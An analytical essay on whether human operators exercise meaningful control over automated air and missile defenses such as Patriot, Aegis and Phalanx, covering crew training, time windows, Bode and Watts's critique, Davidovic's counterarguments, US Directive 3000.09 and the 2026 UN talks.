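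Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, go further and propose that the display show each step of the decision and require the operator to criticize it, ask what-if questions and plan for contingencies. This might reduce automation bias, because an operator who has to criticize a decision cannot simply accept it. But it takes time, so it suits defense against a slow aircraft or a drone far better than defense against a missile that leaves 10 seconds to respond.

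The same article, which NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre published, proposes handing over work gradually, or "graceful degradation". Automation often compensates for a growing problem without alerting anyone, until it reaches its limit and fails suddenly. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat holding its position in a strong current with seaweed around its propeller. The software keeps adding power, and everything looks normal until the engine can do no more. Under their proposal, the system would alert the operator early that it was compensating and show how fast and in which direction the problem was growing, while reducing its own automation.

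A missile battery could do something similar when its information gets worse. If the link that shares friendly tracks failed, the system could stop firing automatically at aircraft but continue against ballistic missiles. If the identification equipment then developed a fault, the system could also prompt the crew to confirm each hostile label on a slow track. The operator would take on one new task at a time and know why. Under this scheme, the crew on watch aboard Gettysburg would have learned that their identification equipment was faulty.

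The proposal works only if the system can detect that something is wrong, and a battery that applies bad classification rules to good data has no fault to detect. Each step must also leave enough time for a person to take over the work. Cowen and Williams want operators to consent to each action except when almost no time remains, but that exception covers the engagements in which takeover is hardest.

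They do not report any test of these ideas. In their planned experiments, experts would choose between computer-generated attack plans, so the results would not show whether gradual handover helps a crew defend itself. Both work for Monterey Technologies, which employs human-factors specialists, so they have a professional interest in better interfaces. The best direct support for these ideas is the general finding that people recover slowly when automation fails suddenly.

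### The expertise a crew needs

An operator has to notice when an earlier decision no longer fits, possibly while everyone else assumes it does. Hawley has mainly argued since 2003 that armies underestimate how much expertise this takes. He and two colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory made this case in detail in a report published the year after the Defense Science Board's findings on Patriot.

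*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that reaching entry-level expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Other researchers put the figure for experts at 10,000 hours. Time at a console doesn't count unless the practice is deliberate, with an instructor who explains why each decision was right or wrong.

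American Patriot crews had far less. The report uses conversations with specialists to estimate how long they took to qualify, and compares that with the time two other groups took.

| Group | Time to qualify | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officers | About 8 months | About 4 months of courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operators | About 9 months | 19 weeks of courses, over half on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
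| Israeli Patriot control officers | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with work in a unit, including junior positions |
| U.S. en route air traffic controllers | 28–40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship |

An American officer could not have reached 5,000 hours of practice in eight months, because full-time work over that period is about 1,400 hours. Israeli operators also had to keep passing practical exams, and anyone who failed was automatically taken off alert duty. An American air traffic controller who moved to another center had to train again for the new center's airspace.

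These comparisons don't show that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns. The Israeli figure includes general officer training, and the report gives no error rates for any of the groups. Norman's 5,000 hours is a general estimate, and the report describes no test of it on missile crews. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers train for the right length of time, and they call for experiments on it. Their argument that the Army set its training times largely for administrative reasons is better supported.

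They also argue that the content of training has to change. Crews first need what the report calls routine expertise, the ability to run an ordinary engagement well, and then adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize that a situation is not ordinary and work out what to do. Drills build routine expertise but can damage adaptive expertise, because crews who are good at the routine come to believe they are ready for anything. The report recommends scenarios that are confusing and include surprises. It warns that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start relying on what they remember of it instead of working through the problem.

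Crews have to learn under which conditions the system becomes unreliable, so that they trust it in some situations and check it in others. Adding the mistakes of 2003 to the syllabus is not enough, because a false ballistic missile track becomes routine once crews expect it. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance where it is likely to fail. They also cite a finding that automation with a reliability below 75% is worse than no automation. They admit that even well-prepared operators may not be able to trust the system selectively under pressure.

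In a 2017 account, Hawley credits the Army with several changes. It accepted that the system is not always right and added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Its training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach operators to question the computer's classifications.

The Army did not adopt the more expensive recommendations. Hawley reports that it had not substantially lengthened training, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley was judging how well the Army had followed his own advice, and his account is nearly ten years old. But it fits with more recent interviews by Drzymala and colleagues, in which soldiers ranked not fully understanding the system as their greatest worry.

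The 2006 report proposes a career path for Patriot operators like that of Army helicopter pilots, many of whom are warrant officers who spend their whole careers flying while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. Operators who stayed at their consoles for years would become more expert, but the Army would have fewer officers with broad experience. The report doesn't estimate how large that loss would be.

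### A five-second minimum

A legislature could also guarantee operators a minimum time to decide. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defenses that could not wait that long would be exempt. ARI says the rule would make human approval the default and require the military to justify removing it.

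ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains that the group arrived at five seconds by choosing a value between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit, about three seconds, comes from the traffic-clip experiment by Lu and colleagues. The paper argues that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in less time than that. It says understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which the gains diminish. For the upper limit, it cites a study of combat identification aids in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

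The lower limit leaves out much of what that experiment found, including that people's judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. On the log-normal curve used earlier, which assumes a spread, about 0.3% of operators could judge within five seconds how everything in a scene was moving, compared with 25% who could grasp its layout. Judging whether an aircraft is climbing or descending is closer to the second task.

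The upper limit of ten seconds is a delay in updating positions, not in making a decision. With that delay, the display shows where a friendly unit was ten seconds ago, and an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second would have moved 2.5 kilometers since then. This doesn't show that ten seconds of thinking makes a decision worse. An operator who waits may receive a newer position and decide better. The target keeps moving in the meantime, but how much that matters depends on its speed and range. Waiting two seconds may be too long for a rocket, while waiting a minute may matter little for a drone.

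ARI also says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, and its April paper cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* for this. Hawley gives no such figure there, and the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference. ARI acknowledges that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the shootdown.

ARI also argues in its paper that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less, which makes it hard to see how five seconds could be enough for judgment. ARI responds that five seconds is a minimum that makes judgment possible, and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. This is a reasonable defense of having a minimum, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be five seconds.

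The exemptions cover most of the weapons discussed so far. ARI excludes active protection systems on vehicles, counter-rocket guns and "other inbound intercepts", because physics sets the time available. Read plainly, that also covers Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome when they defend against missiles and rockets. The minimum would still apply when one of them engages an aircraft, unless the engagement was time-critical. It is less clear whether the minimum would apply to an attack drone, which is both an aircraft and a munition.

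An exemption for incoming missiles depends on somebody deciding that the object is a missile. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, and in the second shootdown it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An exemption based on the computer's label would have covered both engagements, so the minimum would have protected neither aircraft. If the exemption depended instead on what was really in the air, the crew could not have known in time whether the minimum applied. The rule would therefore fail in the kind of error ARI uses to argue for it.

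Where the proposal did apply, it might change little. Under the earlier assumption that an Aegis ship in automatic mode takes about 8 seconds to prepare a shot, the operator already has more than five seconds to stop it if the preparation time counts toward the delay. If it doesn't count, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second comes 1.25 kilometers closer during the delay, which a ship with a long-range interceptor can usually tolerate. The proposal probably matters more for the weapons that worry ARI most, which use machine learning to choose targets on the ground and don't have to stop an incoming missile.

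Five seconds mostly gives an operator time to react. Giving a command takes 1 to 3 seconds, which leaves 2 to 4 seconds to look at the track. That is enough to stop a shot if somebody is already shouting on the radio that the target is friendly, or if the operator has been following the track and has doubts. It is too short for an operator with no earlier doubts or warning to begin questioning the track. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects is still in automatic mode, so a rule about time alone would not make human approval the default. Congress would also have to require the approval.

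ARI's second recommendation may be more useful for defenses like Patriot. It would require the developer of an AI system to document, before the military signs a contract, how the system was tested, how it is known to fail, and where it should not be used. Patriot's software follows written rules rather than learning from data, but its crews in 2003 needed the same information. The Army had it from its own tests and did not pass it on. A list of known failures would have given operators a reason to doubt the system's labels before any track appeared.

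Such a list can contain only what the tests have found. Hawley says that developers often discover how people and automation fail together only by testing a prototype with experienced operators. American military programs do most of that testing shortly before a formal review, when the design is nearly complete and there is seldom money or time to change it. A certificate issued before the contract would come before even this testing, so the military would have to update it after operators had used the system.

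## Judging whether the remaining human role is nominal

The human role on a warship is nominal if nobody aboard can change what happens to a particular track, even with a qualified sailor at every console, a working abort switch and a full set of orders. Lack of time is the most obvious cause, but not the only one. The Vincennes crew had minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 needed outside evidence more than extra time.

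Five questions cover most of what can be missing:

1. Does the person have information the machine lacks, such as a flight plan, a radio call, or the knowledge that the IFF equipment is faulty?
2. Is there enough time to use it? The 1 to 3 seconds it takes to give a command are not enough, because the person also has to check something.
3. Does the person have the authority to act on it without asking somebody who can't answer in time?
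4. Is there a workable alternative to the machine's choice? Holding fire counts only if the defenders can probably survive being wrong.
5. Do people in this job sometimes overrule the machine, and are they usually right when they do?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the role is nominal for that decision. The record of overruling is evidence of whether the other answers hold up in practice, but a short war in which operators never overruled the machine proves little. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the machine's recommendations is a wrong engagement. An operator who would catch every error still has a 90% chance of overruling nothing in the first 100 recommendations, and would need to see about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of overruling the machine at least once.

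Exercises can produce a useful record faster than real operations, because instructors can plant errors. A crew that would catch half of them has a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so a crew that misses all five probably isn't checking. Crews that know the exercise contains errors will look more careful than they are. Instructors should also count the correct recommendations that operators rejected, because an operator who refuses one shot in twenty at random will have a record of overruling the machine without being a useful check on it.

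### The questions applied to Phalanx and Aegis

The answers depend on the threat and on what the person must do, so a weapon can't pass or fail as a whole. The table's short-window case is Phalanx facing a missile just below the speed of sound. Its long-window case is Aegis facing an unidentified aircraft, where the captain of the Vincennes had 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

| Role | Information | Time | Authority | Alternative | Record | Judgment |
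|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx: approving | Perhaps a camera view | 9 s, but a check takes 10–20 s | Yes | Poor: holding fire risks a hit | None public | Nominal as a check |
| Phalanx: vetoing | Only a warning from outside | 3 s | Yes | Poor | None public | Nominal |
| Phalanx: setting the rules | Which threats and friendly aircraft to expect | Minutes to hours | Yes | Leave automatic off and rely on longer-range weapons | Crews do change modes; nobody publishes how often | Real |
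| Aegis: approving | Airline routes, radio calls, other ships | Minutes | Yes | Warn, wait, let it come closer | Little public | Real |
| Aegis: vetoing | The same | About 8 s before launch | Yes | The same | None confirmed | Nominal unless somebody already has a doubt |
| Aegis: setting the rules | Traffic and threats in the area | Hours | Yes | Require consent for slow tracks | Crews can identify tracks by hand | Real |

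A Phalanx operator who must approve the burst can change the outcome by doing nothing, which prevents the burst. But in 9 seconds the operator would have little basis for refusing, and an operator who always approves adds only delay.

The crew's veto on Aegis is weak even though the aircraft is minutes away, because in automatic mode the system fires before the last moment when a shot would still work. The crew's control over whether to fire on a slow aircraft therefore depends mostly on which mode someone chose earlier.

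Setting the rules counts as a real human role in both cases, though perhaps too easily. A captain may have hours to change the settings and full authority to do so, yet leave the defaults in place wherever the ship sails. If the ship's logs never show a departure from the defaults, the captain's control over the settings is as nominal as a veto that nobody has time to use.

The table can't show whether people will choose well. The Vincennes captain would have passed on information, time, authority and alternatives.

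### Bode and Watts on the loss of control

Bode and Watts have made the most sustained case that the human role in these weapons has become nominal. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defense systems from around the world, then examined failures of four kinds of system in the Vincennes shootdown, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

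Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular engagement, control lacks significance when the operator can't deliberate because the system is too fast, its task is too complex, or the demands on the person are too great. Control has also become less meaningful over the years, as each newly automated task took a little more of it away from operators. Operators who once controlled the weapon now supervise it, a role Bode and Watts describe as minimal but impossibly complex.

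Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many favor requiring "meaningful human control". They have mostly treated air defenses as unproblematic, assuming that strict operating limits already provide such control. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to accept a very small human role through decades of everyday use of these systems, and that if negotiators write a rule without examining this practice, the practice will determine what the rule means.

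Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets, where it is known to fail, and the situation around them, and that they be able to question the machine's decision. They also want operators to be able to abort, and they oppose building weapons that make this impossible. They accept that even strict training won't guarantee control in every engagement.

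### What the evidence can support

The catalogue is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because it shows what 28 systems can do and the thesis is about how people use them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Watts explains that he and Bode compiled the catalogue from manufacturers' marketing, defense ministry factsheets, reports by campaigners and research groups, and news stories. He concedes that such sources can't establish whether an army uses a system's autonomous functions, because outsiders can't verify the operator's part in authorizing a strike.

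The failures come closer to showing that the human role is nominal, but Bode and Watts chose them because they were failures. Four disasters can show how control breaks down but not how often, since successful corrections rarely reach the public record. As far as is known, a person also gave the command to fire in nearly all of these cases. Bode and Watts would answer that a person who consents without understanding isn't in control. But poor training, bad communications and fear could explain the same mistakes without automation.

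The study's claim that control has declined needs a comparison with the time before automation, when people also made terrible errors. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down a Korean airliner after following it through the night, and no automated air defense made the decision for him. The study has no data on whether crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes against the same threats.

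The Patriot case is the best supported, because Hawley and the Defense Science Board, working within the American defense establishment, also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software without understanding its faults. Case selection is also less of a problem for the argument about precedent, because a practice that rarely ends in disaster can still set a standard if governments cite it as acceptable, as at least one has.

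### The case against insisting on a person

A critic of Bode and Watts can reply that they look for control in the wrong place, because a captain who decides when to switch a system on, where it may fire and at what targets has already exercised judgment. Davidovic (2022) uses Aegis as an example in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. The commander gives the system more freedom against one kind of threat and requires approval for another, so the system carries out the commander's intention without the commander making every decision.

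Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, also doubts that an operator's distance from the final decision matters morally. An operator might target one enemy because he is in hostile territory, wears the enemy's uniform and is approaching a base with a rocket launcher. Davidovic sees no moral difference between that and instructing a system to engage anybody who meets the same description, provided that the information is equally good.

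The argument depends mostly on that proviso. A description of a ballistic missile written the day before leaves out almost nothing that matters. But an approaching aircraft might be a returning Tornado jet, and the facts that would distinguish it may exist only on the day. Control in advance therefore answers Bode and Watts well for ballistic missiles but poorly for aircraft.

Defenders of these systems also point out that they mostly shoot at munitions. Nine of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged in 2003 were missiles, and destroying a missile kills nobody unless the debris hits someone. That makes these systems different from weapons that target soldiers. But the moral risk lies in the errors, and in the cases that Bode and Watts examined, 767 people died, all aboard aircraft.

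Davidovic's main argument is about safety. Whether a weapon works better with a person approving its shots is a factual question, and she names ship self-defense as a case where it may not. If the person makes the weapon work worse, safety can't be the reason for keeping the person there.

A rough calculation shows that whether a human check saves lives overall depends on the number of incoming missiles. Suppose that a careful check would have caught half of the errors that killed three airmen in 2003, saving 1.5 lives on average, and that each ballistic missile that got through would have killed 10 people. With nine missiles, the check would have caused more deaths than it prevented if it raised each missile's chance of getting through by more than about 1.7 percentage points. With 100 missiles and the same errors, that threshold falls to 0.15 percentage points, which a slow operator would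 easily exceed.

The result reverses when airliners are at risk. If the check made each missile 5 percentage points more likely to get through, and each one that got through killed 10 people, the check would add an average of half a death per missile. Preventing one shootdown that kills 290 people would then offset the added deaths from 580 missiles. The 10 deaths and the 5 points are assumptions, but the calculation favors automatic fire at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack and a human check on slow aircraft wherever airliners fly.

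Davidovic also argues that developers can partly produce an operator's agreement through repeated changes to the display or training, even when the operator has plenty of time. Armies test a weapon together with its trained operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers make these changes until the rejections stop. She imagines testers who distrust the software whenever flashing lights appear in a corner of the screen, so the developers remove the lights.

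She offers no data, and removing a misleading cue can be an improvement. The risk is that developers can correct operators only on errors that appear in the tests. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were wrong for Iraq, and a display tuned to make crews accept them would have removed one of the few remaining chances to notice the mistake. Such tuning also makes a low rate of overruling harder to interpret, because it could mean that the machine is good or that the developers trained its users not to doubt it.

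Davidovic therefore agrees with Bode and Watts that a human role can be an illusion. Bode and Watts would forbid weapons that make control illusory, but Davidovic worries that insisting on control distracts from other remedies, which for some uses might include not using AI at all.

### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. Before anyone develops a new one, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and senior officials must approve it again before it enters service. Most automated air and missile defenses can avoid this review under an exemption with several conditions:

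- An operator must supervise the weapon.
- It must select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- Its purpose must be local defense against attacks that are time-critical or that come in such numbers that they saturate the defense.
- It must protect either a fixed installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The weapon may be elsewhere and linked by a network.

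A separate exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Phalanx on a ship and a counter-rocket gun at a base fit the conditions closely. Patriot firing automatically at aircraft fits them less well, because a fighter jet is equipment with a person inside, and the rule doesn't address that case.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Officials must still document why a system qualifies, and the general testing requirements still apply. The display must show trained operators what the system is doing and which actions they are responsible for, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a system can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

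US Defense Department policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 directive, which never used the phrase "human in the loop." The 2023 directive defines supervision as the ability to step in and stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. An operator who couldn't stop the first wrong shot but could prevent the fourth might satisfy that definition. A Phalanx crew with 3 seconds to intervene could therefore count as supervising the gun, even though its veto over any one burst is nominal.

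The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so it still covers the weapon when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile. This makes it easier to apply than the five-second minimum ARI proposed in 2026, but it doesn't protect the misidentified aircraft.

Officials have also never defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the U.S. mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable, given how much the time windows vary. The vagueness also means that no crew can cite the directive to show that its role is too small.

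### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security described the update as pending on July 24. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. It may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the president's order also called for a classified annex.

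Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28 to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. In it, he set a 10-day target for legal reviews and asked commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the Pentagon said it left the rules for operating these weapons unchanged.

According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive and give the reason and expected duration. A defense that meets the exemption doesn't need a waiver, so the notices would presumably not cover it, and Congress may learn little about air defenses from them.

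### What states have said at the United Nations

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Watts's evidence to Parliament shows that the United States brought up existing air defenses at these talks more than once. In 2018 its delegation described "defensive autonomous weapon systems" that help target incoming missiles. In 2020 it said that states had used autonomous functions in weapons for decades. It also gave a presentation on the American counter-rocket system, including how operators and the machine divide the work.

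These statements are good evidence for Bode and Watts's view that a government treats existing defenses as a precedent. But Bode and Watts called the norm unspoken, and the United States had been discussing it in the talks before they published. Outside scrutiny of how crews use these systems is missing, and a government's own presentation is a poor substitute for it.

Britain says it opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A government could argue that design, testing and a captain's choice of mode satisfy this standard, even when nobody can stop a particular shot.

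By 2026 the negotiators were closer to an agreement on autonomous weapons in general. In September, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites The Washington Post, the American and Russian delegations got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person verify any AI-selected military target before a strike. Critics feared this would lead to more civilian deaths. If the requirement had covered incoming missiles, a Phalanx crew would not have had time to meet it. An exception for munitions would have solved that problem while keeping the rule for aircraft.

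The treaty's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions under the treaty need consensus.

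The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Most air defenses would probably fall under the restrictions. How much of an operator's role had to be real rather than nominal would then depend on how strict those restrictions were.

### Blaming an operator who could not have intervened

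Davidovic notes that many people want a human in the loop so that somebody is responsible when things go wrong. An inquiry can name a nominal operator as the person responsible, but blaming them is fair only if they could have acted differently, which is usually a matter of degree.

Suppose a crew has 8 seconds after a warning to veto an automatic shot, and a trained operator typically needs 10. On the log-normal curve used earlier, with a spread of 0.5, only about one trained operator in three would be fast enough, so being late is weak evidence that an operator was at fault. An inquiry should compare the operator with others who had the same training, screen and time, rather than with somebody who already knows that the track was a friendly jet. That would have been a better way to judge the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the second 2003 shootdown.

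An operator can still be at fault for an earlier mistake. Someone who switched a gun to automatic and forgot to tell the relief watch had time to avoid the mistake, and so did someone who saw an equipment fault and failed to report it. The sailors aboard Gettysburg who didn't know that their IFF equipment was faulty should be judged differently from anyone who knew and didn't report it.

When the operator could not have acted, responsibility usually lies with people who had more time. A commander chose the mode, engineers wrote the classification criteria, and a headquarters decided how much training to give. In Patriot's case, the Army's own board judged that training to be too little. Bode and Watts say that operators are unintentionally "set up to fail", which puts much of the fault with the institutions that designed the job.

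When fault is spread this widely, each person can blame somebody else. American policy only partly addresses this. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate care" from those who authorize a weapon's use, those who direct it and those who operate it. The appropriate care presumably depends on what each of them can do, but the directive doesn't specify how to divide responsibility when the operator could do nothing. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz read the 2026 presidential order as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

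Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added language on "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force to the annual defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A law can make a commander answer for whatever a weapon does, as navies hold captains answerable for their ships. That gives commanders a reason to choose settings carefully, and it can be fair even when the commander isn't personally to blame for a particular shot. Holding the operator answerable in the same way would be much harder to justify, because the operator often chose neither the weapon's mode nor the training.
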